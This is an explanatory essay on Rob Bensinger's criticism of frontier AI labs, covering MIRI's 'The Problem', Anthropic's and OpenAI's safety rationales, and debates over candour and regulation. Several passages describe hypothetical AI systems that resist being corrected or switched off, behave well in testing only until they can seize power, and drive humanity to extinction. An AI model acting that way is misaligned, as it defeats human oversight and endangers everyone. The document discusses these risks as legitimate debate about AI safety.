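# Rob Bensinger's criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier AI labs

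## Who Rob Bensinger is, and why some people worried about AI build it

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI spent two decades on the technical side of AI risk and now campaigns for an enforced international agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all important intellectual tasks. Bensinger is a persistent public critic of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He disagrees with them about whether they speak plainly about the danger, whether they keep their commitments, and whether having a safety-minded company in the race is better than having none.

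Many of the people he criticises share his fear. OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose leaders said openly that AI could end in catastrophe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. The dispute is therefore largely among people who think AI could kill everyone but disagree about what to do.

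Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013, according to its staff page *Rob Bensinger*, and in April 2026 he said he had worked there for 13 years. His job is to explain MIRI's research and strategy to outsiders. He also writes a great deal under his own name on the social network X, on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with limited resources and an early source of money and staff for AI safety. His LessWrong posts from 2023 and 2024 include a long structured argument for expecting ruin from advanced AI, a response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an essay on personal identity. In 2025 he replied to the philosopher William MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by his MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. When another researcher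 told him he had misread MacAskill, Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident and promised to link to the objection at the top of his post.

Bensinger writes in his profile that his posts are his own views unless he indicates otherwise, and adds of his employer, MIRI, that "we agree about an awful lot". The accusations he makes on X are therefore his and not MIRI's, but MIRI shares the premises behind them, and he was the main writer of the essay in which it set them out.

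### The argument of "The Problem"

MIRI's *The Problem* appeared on the institute's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. Mitchell Howe contributed throughout, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it.

The case starts from the claim that nothing limits AI to human-level ability. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and within three days played far better than any human. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. AI systems could also take over the research that produces more capable AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

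MIRI overstated how quickly AI surpasses people. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A commenter named chess, Go and essay writing as counterexamples. One of the essay's defenders granted that the passage was hyperbolic, and estimated that Go programs took about eight years to get from competent to far better than any human, and chess programs about forty. Human ability can still be far below the highest level possible. But a gap of years would give researchers time to work with roughly human-level systems, and the two sides disagree about how useful that time would be.

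The next step in the argument concerns goal-directed behaviour. Stockfish, the top chess program, changes its plans freely but always plays to win. MIRI argues that long, complicated jobs in an unpredictable world require the same combination, so a company that wants AI to do them will end up with systems that steer persistently towards particular outcomes. This doesn't require feelings or desires. If nobody intended the outcome, anything likely to prevent it is still an obstacle for the system to get around, including people trying to correct its goal or switch it off.

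Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and MIRI divides it in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that stays safe even when a very capable system pursues it as far as it can. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the chosen goal at all, which MIRI considers the more fundamental difficulty. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals, and they cannot tell from good scores what goals it has learned. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

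MIRI also doesn't expect developers to be able to rely on testing. A system with no chance of seizing power may behave well because its goals are good or because behaving well is its best available move, and an observer couldn't tell which. The difference would show only when the system really could take over, and by then a mistake may be irreversible. Developers would therefore have to solve many problems on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

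In this argument, a wrong goal leads easily to extinction, because more resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal, and humans use resources and could build a rival system. MIRI compares humans to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders clear without malice. As a minimum estimate of what superintelligence could do, the essay describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, though it notes that experiments would slow them down.

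MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. This number is a judgement, and the essay gives no calculation to support it. The essay proposes a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers can align it, which could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, MIRI wants an "off switch", which would require governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle in advance how to carry out a shutdown. On this view, it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence.

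### The case for building it

Anthropic's leaders think that no company can prevent powerful AI by staying out of the field, but that how developers build it makes a great deal of difference. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote of a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that because many actors can build it, how they build it matters enormously. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The essay also proposes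 principles for AI legislation.

Even if a careful developer is better than a careless one, people who care about safety could study smaller models at a university instead of training the most powerful ones themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the company's founding, argued that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, so nobody could make much progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on feedback from AI instead of people, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to demonstrate it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, the company argued, because research on a model's internals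 and its training requires developing the system in house.

Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it said too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier, and it called weighing these risks a balancing act.

Anthropic also declined to say how hard alignment is, and planned for a range of possibilities. If existing techniques already largely suffice, Anthropic's choices matter less and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. The company hoped its research would matter most if catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort could avert it. If nobody can control a system far more capable than people, Anthropic saw its role as collecting evidence of this and warning others, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous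 AI. The company warned that a very bad situation might look like a good one until very powerful systems exist, and said it should act as though it might be in the bad one until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

In the same document, the company said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. This was an early description of a responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a company publishes the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models.

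Joe Carlsmith has made the case for joining such a company while conceding most of what its critics say. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work, and came to lead a team that investigated how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left at the end of October 2025 for a job at Anthropic, due to start in mid-November, helping to design the character and written constitution of its model, Claude. Speaking only for himself, he gave his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

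Carlsmith judged Anthropic "net positive in expectation", though with less confidence than he would have liked. He wrote in a footnote that a frontier lab can push for good industry norms, publish alignment research on frontier models, demonstrate frightening model behaviour, advocate the right regulations and pauses, and inform decision-makers about the technical situation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighed its contribution to race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he cautioned that this comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he distrusted any story in which the company does good in ways that cripple its own business.

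Carlsmith also considered whether Anthropic should stop. One could argue that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all would do better by cooperating, and that Anthropic should therefore follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. He answered that some competitors' stated intentions suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. He did think a time might come when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so if it did.

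In the rest of the post, Carlsmith put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits and said he thought no lab had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he could see was to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems solve the problem in time. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any of these companies to try. One reader on the EA Forum took the post as a full justification for not working at Anthropic and was baffled by its conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and the answers differently.

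### Shared premises and the points of division

Bensinger could agree with much of Carlsmith's post. Both think superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to build it safely, and the second point was Anthropic's stated position in 2023. The journalist Ali (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10% and acknowledged that the company still had no plan to solve the problem. Everyone here also agrees that competition makes things worse. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that it pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. MIRI's Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, summarised the lab leaders' defence as saying that they cannot stop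 the race but can take part in it more safely than their competitors.

The two sides disagree first about how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, while things look grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problems are well beyond that. Anthropic's researchers work empirically, trying methods on real models, seeing what fails and improving the methods. MIRI argues in its "first critical try" argument that this process will fail where it matters most.

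Researchers who take the danger seriously dispute that too. In the comments on *The Problem*, Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research objected that the essay left out a period, perhaps years long, in which AI systems are about as good as people at research. Humans could study those systems, control them and use them for alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that people who raise a dragon from a harmless infant must still be right about the adult the first time it can burn down the city, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Shlegeris agreed that the situations before and after that point differ, but denied that the difference makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He asked which features of the new situation would defeat the old methods. Yudkowsky answered that too many things would change at once for people to foresee them all.

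The other disagreement is over whether rival governments could agree to a worldwide ban and enforce it on each other. If they can't, MIRI's alternative to racing is impossible. In April 2026 Bensinger described this as "hard but maybe doable", and pointed out that governments have banned frightening technologies before and have adopted policies that cost them money. Amodei had called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Bensinger wrote that Amodei dismisses the possibility that the United States and China could agree to avoid superintelligence, and that this dismissal could easily be self-fulfilling too.

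Carlsmith's position is between theirs. He supports a global halt of the right kind, but he does not want to rely entirely on a very long or indefinite one, and he thinks somebody has to do the safety research that a halt would allow time for. He also thinks people inside the labs can help bring about restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing regulation. But the only justification he accepts for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway, and an agreement that stopped everyone would remove it.

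## OpenAI, and how his judgement of the labs changed after 2022

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* praised OpenAI for publishing a plan that his colleagues thought was wrong. OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Bensinger was writing up Eliezer Yudkowsky's point, and Nate Soares helped edit the piece and endorsed its main points. The piece is therefore better evidence of how MIRI's leaders saw the labs in 2022 than of how Bensinger did.

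OpenAI's blog post *Our approach to alignment research* had described the company's plan to train models on human feedback, use AI to help people judge work they could not easily check, and eventually have AI systems do alignment research themselves. Bensinger called this a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Early in 2023, Soares told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the approach basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very aligned.

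Yudkowsky and Soares still thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Bensinger explained that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can see whether they fit together. Nobody expected events to follow the plan, but when something unexpected happens, the company can tell which assumption has failed and what else it has to change. If every lab published a plan, the labs could compete to have the most reasonable one. A plan could branch where the company was uncertain, and it could be vague about anything that might help others build more capable AI. But it had to be more concrete than building AGI and trusting the company to be especially conscientious afterwards.

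Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals at both companies had plans or pieces of plans, but that neither company had agreed on one. Bensinger added in a footnote that he had not shown any of the labs a draft, that the information might be wrong or out of date, and that he hoped "we're completely wrong".

The post also asked readers to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs. MIRI wanted to find out whether other people would notice a fatal flaw without its help.

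### The argument over drafts

Most of the discussion under the post was about whether MIRI should have shown it to the labs first. One commenter asked what MIRI would have lost by doing so. Another, who had interviewed many people who write on LessWrong and the EA Forum, objected to any norm of checking with organisations before writing about them. This commenter said that checking doubles or triples the effort of writing, and that the expectation had already stopped people from saying important things.

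Bensinger wanted EA Forum discussions to be more like conversations between peers at an academic conference, though he didn't oppose sharing drafts. He thought heavily polished writing often hides people's reasons for their beliefs, because writers substitute reasons that sound more respectable. Private review also moves a text closer to what the group already thinks. Readers then see the same opinion in several places and mistake it for several independent judgements.

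One critic replied that MIRI was a poor choice to set this example, because people in EA take MIRI seriously on AI whatever it writes, so a flawed criticism from MIRI can silence less established people who disagree. The critic added that MIRI's staff are paid for this work and that contacting the labs would have taken them little time. Another complaint was that the post was somewhat misleading if the labs had done plenty of strategic thinking and merely lacked an agreed document.

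On this post the critics had the better case. Yudkowsky's impression was a factual claim about what was happening inside two companies, and an email might have settled it. The worry about intimidated writers is a good reason not to require such emails, but Bensinger agreed that he did not need the encouragement. He offered to publicise replies from DeepMind and Anthropic staff and to edit the post, and he said readers should think less of MIRI's judgement if it turned out to be wrong.

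The founding of the labs came up only in passing, when a commenter who defended MIRI's decision wrote that creating DeepMind and OpenAI had both been bad ideas. The commenter denied that starting an AGI organisation is always a bad idea, since that would mean humanity should never build AGI.

The two companies' later publications fit Soares's guess better than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, sets out a range of scenarios for how hard alignment might be. That spring a DeepMind researcher shared slides on the alignment team's strategy, noting that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them and that they were not a complete plan. Google DeepMind has since published a paper of more than a hundred pages on the risks and possible safeguards. One of the company's staff complained on LessWrong that almost nobody outside it seemed to care whether the approach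 was consistent or likely to work. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind and Anthropic were held back less by a shortage of good plans than by leaders who would not approve moderately costly safety measures. If that is right, publishing a plan achieves less than MIRI hoped in 2022.

### OpenAI's defenders and MIRI's reply

Some people who took the danger seriously defended OpenAI. In August 2022, a former employee explained on LessWrong why colleagues had thought it acceptable to build the technology. Many of them believed, much as Anthropic's leaders do, that dangerous AI was coming anyway and that who built it and how mattered more than when. They also worried about a "hardware overhang", in which chips kept improving while AI research went slowly, so that developers could later scale up their systems very suddenly. The former employee thought this effect was real, but also thought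 OpenAI had sped up AI progress without adequately considering the downsides.

Altman also asked his critics for comments, and early in 2023 he sent Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of OpenAI's intentions. Soares welcomed much of it, including a promise to operate as if the risks were existential. He objected to the idea that releasing a series of weaker systems would let OpenAI avoid having only one shot at getting AGI right. In the published version Altman replaced "avoid" with "minimize". He also added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, after Soares had written that work on capabilities was far ahead of work on alignment. Overall, Soares thought Altman had made room for other views without engaging with the arguments. Soares then published blunter versions of his comments, writing that OpenAI seemed to be on track "to get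 everyone killed".

Not everyone who supported a pause shared this view of OpenAI. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) calls for "less vilification of OpenAI" in its subtitle. It was written by an early signatory of the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" who favoured agreements to pause superintelligence development but felt positive about OpenAI overall.

By 2025 OpenAI had a new web page on its approach to safety, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* criticized it. The response is part of a series in which each piece gives only its author's opinions, so it is not MIRI's official position and can't be taken as Bensinger's. Like the 2022 challenge, it starts by thanking OpenAI for publishing something. OpenAI's underlying plan had not changed much. The company still believed that it could use more intelligent AI to align superintelligence,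 and said that this was "not yet proven".

The response argues that this gets the burden of proof backwards. An AI system able to solve alignment might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are, or whether they differ at all. A company working towards the first may reach the second before it. OpenAI presented its approach as scientific because it learns from each system it deploys, but the response sees no scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. It quotes a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer, and a 1997 Mobil advertisement on global warming, to show how companies can use uncertainty as an excuse.

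MIRI's response is strongest where it compares OpenAI's new page with the company's older statements. In 2015 Altman wrote that he was not very optimistic about containing an advanced system with measures such as isolated computers, because humans would always be the weak link. The 2025 page recommended secure containment and remote monitoring without that caveat. It mentioned an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" but did not name extinction. OpenAI also expected AI to change the world more within a few years than it has changed since the 1500s, yet described progress as "continuous" and treated this as a reason for optimism, which the response called doublespeak.

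Another comparison is weaker. OpenAI cited its June 2022 work on AI-written critiques, which help people find flaws in AI-written summaries, as an example of a safety method that improves as models do. The response objects that a year later the company admitted its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. But that admission was about techniques that rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and critiques are meant to extend that ability. They may fail to do so, but the two statements don't contradict each other.

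### Bensinger in his own voice

In comments from 2024 and 2025, Bensinger went further than asking for plans. In a 2024 reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, he wanted governments to stop private labs from causing a catastrophe. He still thought some people should work on alignment, because nobody can rule out a series of breakthroughs. But he believed that alignment researchers as a group had so far mainly brought AGI closer. In his view, much of the work labelled alignment had either sped up the field or provided cover for making it more competitive. This directly challenges the labs' main justification for existing, but he offered it as his impression and did not name the research he had in mind.

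In 2025, during the exchange over William MacAskill's book review, Bensinger listed the claims MIRI cares about most, including that the labs are "wildly irresponsible", that governments should get very involved, and that the world might at some point want a slowdown or halt. He wrote that agreement on these points mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk of catastrophe was 20–50% or much worse. Someone who finds MIRI's estimate of 90% absurd could therefore accept most of his criticism of the companies.

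The same exchange is a reason to treat his readings of other people with care. MacAskill had called the risk of a misaligned AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he had barely noticed the line, and that it could have been a polite way to describe a one-in-10,000 risk. Buck Shlegeris told him that MIRI staff often make the related mistake of hearing a claim that a plan guarantees success when someone says that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world. Even after conceding his mistake, Bensinger expected most readers of the review to underestimate how worried MacAskill was, as he had.

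### The grant to OpenAI

In April 2026, Bensinger gave his account of OpenAI's origins during an argument about whether effective altruism had made AI more or less dangerous. He thought the movement's net effect was probably positive, but he was highly uncertain. He counted Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI among the harms and called the bet "a disaster".

According to Bensinger, MIRI privately voiced doubts about OpenAI early on. People replied that it was crucial to support Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was untrustworthy. They thought OpenAI was a great improvement because it was a nonprofit, the people running it were openly alarmed about extinction, and it was short of cash despite Musk's verbal promises, so a donor could get seats on the board. Bensinger did not name these people, but Musk's fear of what Hassabis might do with AGI is a well-known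 part of OpenAI's founding story.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, hoping to improve the lab's approach to safety and governance. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, joined OpenAI's board. A LessWrong commenter later called the grant a pretty good way to have an effect, if the money bought a board seat and helped safety-conscious staff rise within OpenAI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

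A seat on the board turned out to give little control. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of them, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Toner and most of the others who had voted against him left the board. A law firm's review later found his conduct had not required his removal. In 2026 Bensinger called Altman a "pathological liar", which goes well beyond what the board said.

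So the grant failed to secure lasting influence, but "disaster" is a stronger claim. The $30 million was small beside the billions of dollars OpenAI later raised from investors. To show that the grant did great harm, Bensinger would need to argue that OpenAI would have grown more slowly or behaved better without it, perhaps because the grant made the company respectable among people who worried about AI. He did not make that argument in April 2026. He drew a narrower lesson, that people around Open Philanthropy are bad at telling a lab marginally better than its rivals from one that is "good enough to actually succeed".

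### How much his judgement changed

His tone is much harsher than it was in 2022. He explained in April 2026 that many milder conversations over the years had not produced the reckoning or change of course he would have expected. He acknowledged that bluntness might have been the wrong approach and called his original post on X sloppy. Some of the difference also comes from the setting, since in 2022 he was presenting his colleagues' challenge to companies they hoped would answer, while in 2026 he was arguing under his own name.

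His main target changed as well. In 2022 he praised OpenAI and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind. In 2026 he directed most of his criticism at Anthropic, even though he considered it more candid than OpenAI. He was arguing about EA's influence, and he thought much of the movement now served as a source of staff for Anthropic. How much he criticizes each company is therefore a poor guide to which one he thinks is worse.

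He also came to expect less from voluntary action. The 2022 challenge was based on the idea that a lab might improve its strategy if it had to write it down and defend it against other labs' plans. By 2024 he was asking governments to stop the labs. He still makes demands of the companies, but now he wants them to warn the public and lawmakers plainly, which would make it easier for governments to act.

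Before his quarrel with Anthropic, Bensinger already believed that institutions should speak openly, and he has applied that belief to his own side. In the 2022 comments he wrote that EA should not pretend to be better than it is, even if the truth would outrage its members. In 2024 he pressed the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, on why it had not published an account of what went wrong with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and EA donor. An employee told him that a British regulator was still investigating a related charity and might misread anything the centre published. Bensinger then wrote that reasonable people could disagree about the decision, though he still suspected that the centre was underestimating the harm done by its silence.

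## Whether Anthropic speaks plainly about the danger

In April 2026 somebody on X asked Bensinger why he thought EA's overall effect on AI risk was only about 55% likely to be positive. He wrote his answer as a quick follow-up but published it as a separate post, without explaining the context. In it, he accused people who fear AI of hiding how afraid they are, and some of the sharpest objections came from people who share that fear.

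### The exchange of April 2026

In the post, Bensinger only briefly mentioned EA's part in funding and staffing two leading AI companies. He mainly criticized how people in the movement talk. He thought they work out how to spin what they say instead of reporting their impressions, and that they appeal to modesty when it helps them dismiss views they dislike.

Bensinger attributed a "very strange and perverse set of views" to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", to the extent that their public statements reflected what they thought. He said they expect AI to become vastly superhuman soon, but believe a good scientist refuses to speculate about the new dangers this could bring and worries only about problems that show up in today's data. According to him, they also want everyone who is worried to play down their concern, so that they look respectable and build influence for a later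 opportunity. He also objected to where they place the burden of proof.

Bensinger argued that ordinary scientists would have done better, because they are often bad at political games, know it, and tend to say what concerns them. Society, he said, depends on people blurting out their views, or at least having agendas simple enough to understand. When specialists stretch the truth for complicated reasons, outsiders can no longer tell what is going on.

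Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky had written on his blog that his probability of doom was 50%, and had said he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", had wished for five to ten more years before AGI, and had written that humanity needs to wake up. They had not said that every strategy except a pause is hopeless, but Alexander thought that was because they don't believe it.

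Alexander also argued that bluntness can backfire. He blamed MIRI for helping to start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and spreading excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had also warned that superintelligence would destroy the world, he acknowledged, but investors may have paid less attention to that part. Bensinger called this a myth. He wrote that MIRI had been obsessed for more than 20 years with avoiding messages that could speed up AI, and that this had constrained everything he had written there. So he accepts that people should think about the effects of what they say, but he objects that Anthropic is careful "in exactly the wrong direction", because it tries not to sound alarmist when it should try not to sound reassuring.

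Buck Shlegeris thought both men were wrong. He suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours, possibly in his whole life, talking to Open Philanthropy's people about these subjects. Its AI staff, who had included Karnofsky, Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, had spent years thinking through superintelligence in detail. Shlegeris had never felt any pressure from them to play down his concerns. He called most of the post a strawman, said Bensinger should be ashamed of it, and advised readers to put very little trust in Bensinger's accounts of what other people believe.

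But Shlegeris found parts of it fair to Anthropic. He thought the charge of refusing to speculate reasonably described a simple version of what Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan say. He thought the charge of coordinated silence fitted the company less well, because its leaders don't think of themselves as coordinating with other worried people. Shlegeris also told Alexander that MIRI had no strategy of undermining EA, and Alexander apologised and withdrew his claim that it did.

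Another participant defended Bensinger's post as reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, about the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought it had also once been true of some Open Philanthropy researchers, including Cotra. Shlegeris had ChatGPT search her writings, and it found mostly caveats, such as a request not to share a draft report widely. The two men disagreed about whether this supported the claim. The defender said he could find quotations but that it would take a long time, and he did not pursue it. His claim about the Open Philanthropy researchers therefore relied largely on his memory of the impression they had made.

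Bensinger had meanwhile written Alexander a long reply on X, which restated his criticism with Anthropic as its main target. He then apologised to Shlegeris for seeming to criticise Open Philanthropy's staff in general, many of whom he thought had very reasonable views. He admitted that he had mixed up the current views of Amodei and a few other key figures with habits he saw across the movement. He also admitted that he had sarcastically written his own objections into his summaries of what those figures think. He was still unsure how to divide the blame for the habits among Open Philanthropy, EA's Oxford wing and MIRI's own circle.

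He had made a similar mistake the year before, over MacAskill's book review. Bensinger concluded from the short review that MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power and was more or less asking governments to sit back. MacAskill replied that he held neither position and that having the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. He granted that he had worded one sentence poorly, and he had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked the alarm he felt. In both disputes Bensinger noticed something real in what people had written but misread the rest of their outlook, so his quotations from Anthropic's leaders are better evidence than his account of what they think.

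### The test of candour

In the long reply, Bensinger's test for speaking plainly was whether "the average statement from Anthropic", weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, adequately informs people who don't already know how dangerous the situation is. Anthropic could fail this test even if all of Alexander's quotations are accurate, because a frightening remark in an interview counts for little if the website and product announcements sound calm.

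Bensinger held Anthropic to a high standard because he considers it evil by default to build something that endangers everyone. He thinks a company cannot begin to justify doing so unless it raises the loudest possible alarm. He agreed that Anthropic does well compared with most companies, which don't warn the public about their products unless the law requires it. But he pointed out that its front page had no urgent banner warning people in plain words and asking them to write to their member of Congress. He also wanted the company to have someone check its tweets for any that imply business as usual.

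Neither Bensinger nor Alexander applied the test, which would require collecting a fair sample of Anthropic's statements, weighting them by prominence and finding out what uninformed readers took from them. Both men instead offered examples they had picked. Weighting by prominence also gives almost no importance to what a company tells lawmakers in private, even though those conversations may affect policy more than a website does.

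Whether Anthropic's warnings are adequate also depends on how large the danger is. Shlegeris believes that Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and he considers this view indefensible. If Shlegeris is right, much of Amodei's calm is an honest mistake. Bensinger's original post accused specialists of "visibly dissembling", which would mean they believe the danger is worse than they say. His test can't establish that. It can only show that the public is poorly informed, which could happen even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

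When asked on stage in 2025, for example, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly." Bensinger objected that nobody outside the field knows what that phrase means, and Alexander's comments support the objection. Alexander quoted the figure as proof of how worried Amodei was, but later agreed with Shlegeris that Amodei doesn't find an AI takeover very plausible. Alexander thought Amodei was more worried about something like a permanent dictatorship, so the 25% may consist mainly of futures in which human tyrants control AI. Someone who heard only the phrase could not have known whether Amodei meant tyranny, an economic collapse or the death of everyone.

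### What Amodei told Congress

Bensinger granted that Amodei is sometimes strikingly candid on podcasts, but said he speaks differently to lawmakers. He quoted a passage in which Amodei wrote that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes them hard to approach through policy. Amodei suggested approaching them indirectly, by dealing with more imminent risks as practice. Bensinger thought it was unjustified to call these risks distant when Amodei expected powerful AI so soon.

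The quotation is genuine, but it comes from Amodei's written testimony for a Senate subcommittee hearing held on July 25, 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). Bensinger gave no date for it. In 2024 he had criticised remarks on the same subject by Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, and he complained that Amodei was still making "the same incredibly misleading elisions" two years after someone had pointed out the problem to Clark. Testimony from 2023 cannot show that Amodei ignored a warning from 2024, and Bensinger did not quote a more recent statement to lawmakers.

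Amodei's testimony was also less dismissive than the passage suggests. He told the senators that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real". He added that he and the heads of other major AI companies had signed a statement calling these risks a challenge humanity should not neglect. Even so, a senator new to the subject would have left thinking that the worst dangers were remote and that Congress could work up to them by dealing with easier problems first. Bensinger is right that this was poor preparation for what Amodei expected. But the testimony comes from a single hearing, held almost three years before the argument in which Bensinger cited it.

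### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei's January 2026 essay is better evidence because it is recent, long and meant for the public. In it, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and suggested that a security adviser might call this the most serious threat in a century.

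Bensinger objected to the text around these passages. Near the beginning, Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means, among other things, thinking about AI risks in "a quasi-religious way". He says that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and that they demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Amodei names nobody, but Bensinger took the target to be Yudkowsky and Soares, and called the opening a tirade full of strawmen. When Alexander accused MIRI of attacking its allies, Bensinger asked why it was cooperative for Amodei to criticise MIRI in this way but not for MIRI to criticise Amodei.

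The most specific charge of strawmanning concerns a later passage, in which Amodei wrote that the pessimists' argument depends on a hidden assumption that an AI model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He countered that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically complex. MIRI called his reading of the argument a common misconception. Yudkowsky said he had talked about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous.

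A commenter on LessWrong defended Amodei against the charge, using Yudkowsky's own example. Suppose a superintelligence values a hundred simple things and adds up their values, and each extra unit of a thing is worth less than the one before. This value falls towards zero faster for some things than for others. Once the system has plenty of everything, it gains most by putting its remaining resources into whatever loses value most slowly. Almost the whole universe then becomes that one thing, and the system looks monomaniacal from outside, however many goals it started with. The commenter thought Amodei had described the feared behaviour accurately enough but was wrong to call it a hidden assumption, since people had argued for it at length.

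That seems right, and it makes Amodei's fault smaller than Bensinger alleged. MIRI does argue for this step in *The Problem*. Amodei could have disputed the argument but should not have implied that nobody had made one. He also accepted a more moderate version of the pessimists' case, writing that the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is "a recipe for existential danger".

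Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, had a different criticism, which Bensinger quoted with approval. He thought Amodei strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered", and that it would not be imposing unreasonable risk if it led the field and had a little time to spare for caution. Greenblatt disagreed, and expected that many of Anthropic's own safety staff did too. He wanted Amodei to stress that most humans might be killed, which someone skimming the essay could miss. He also wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government would do from what Amodei thought was politically possible. A reader of the essay cannot tell whether Amodei recommends modest measures because he thinks they are sufficient or because he has given up hope of stronger ones.

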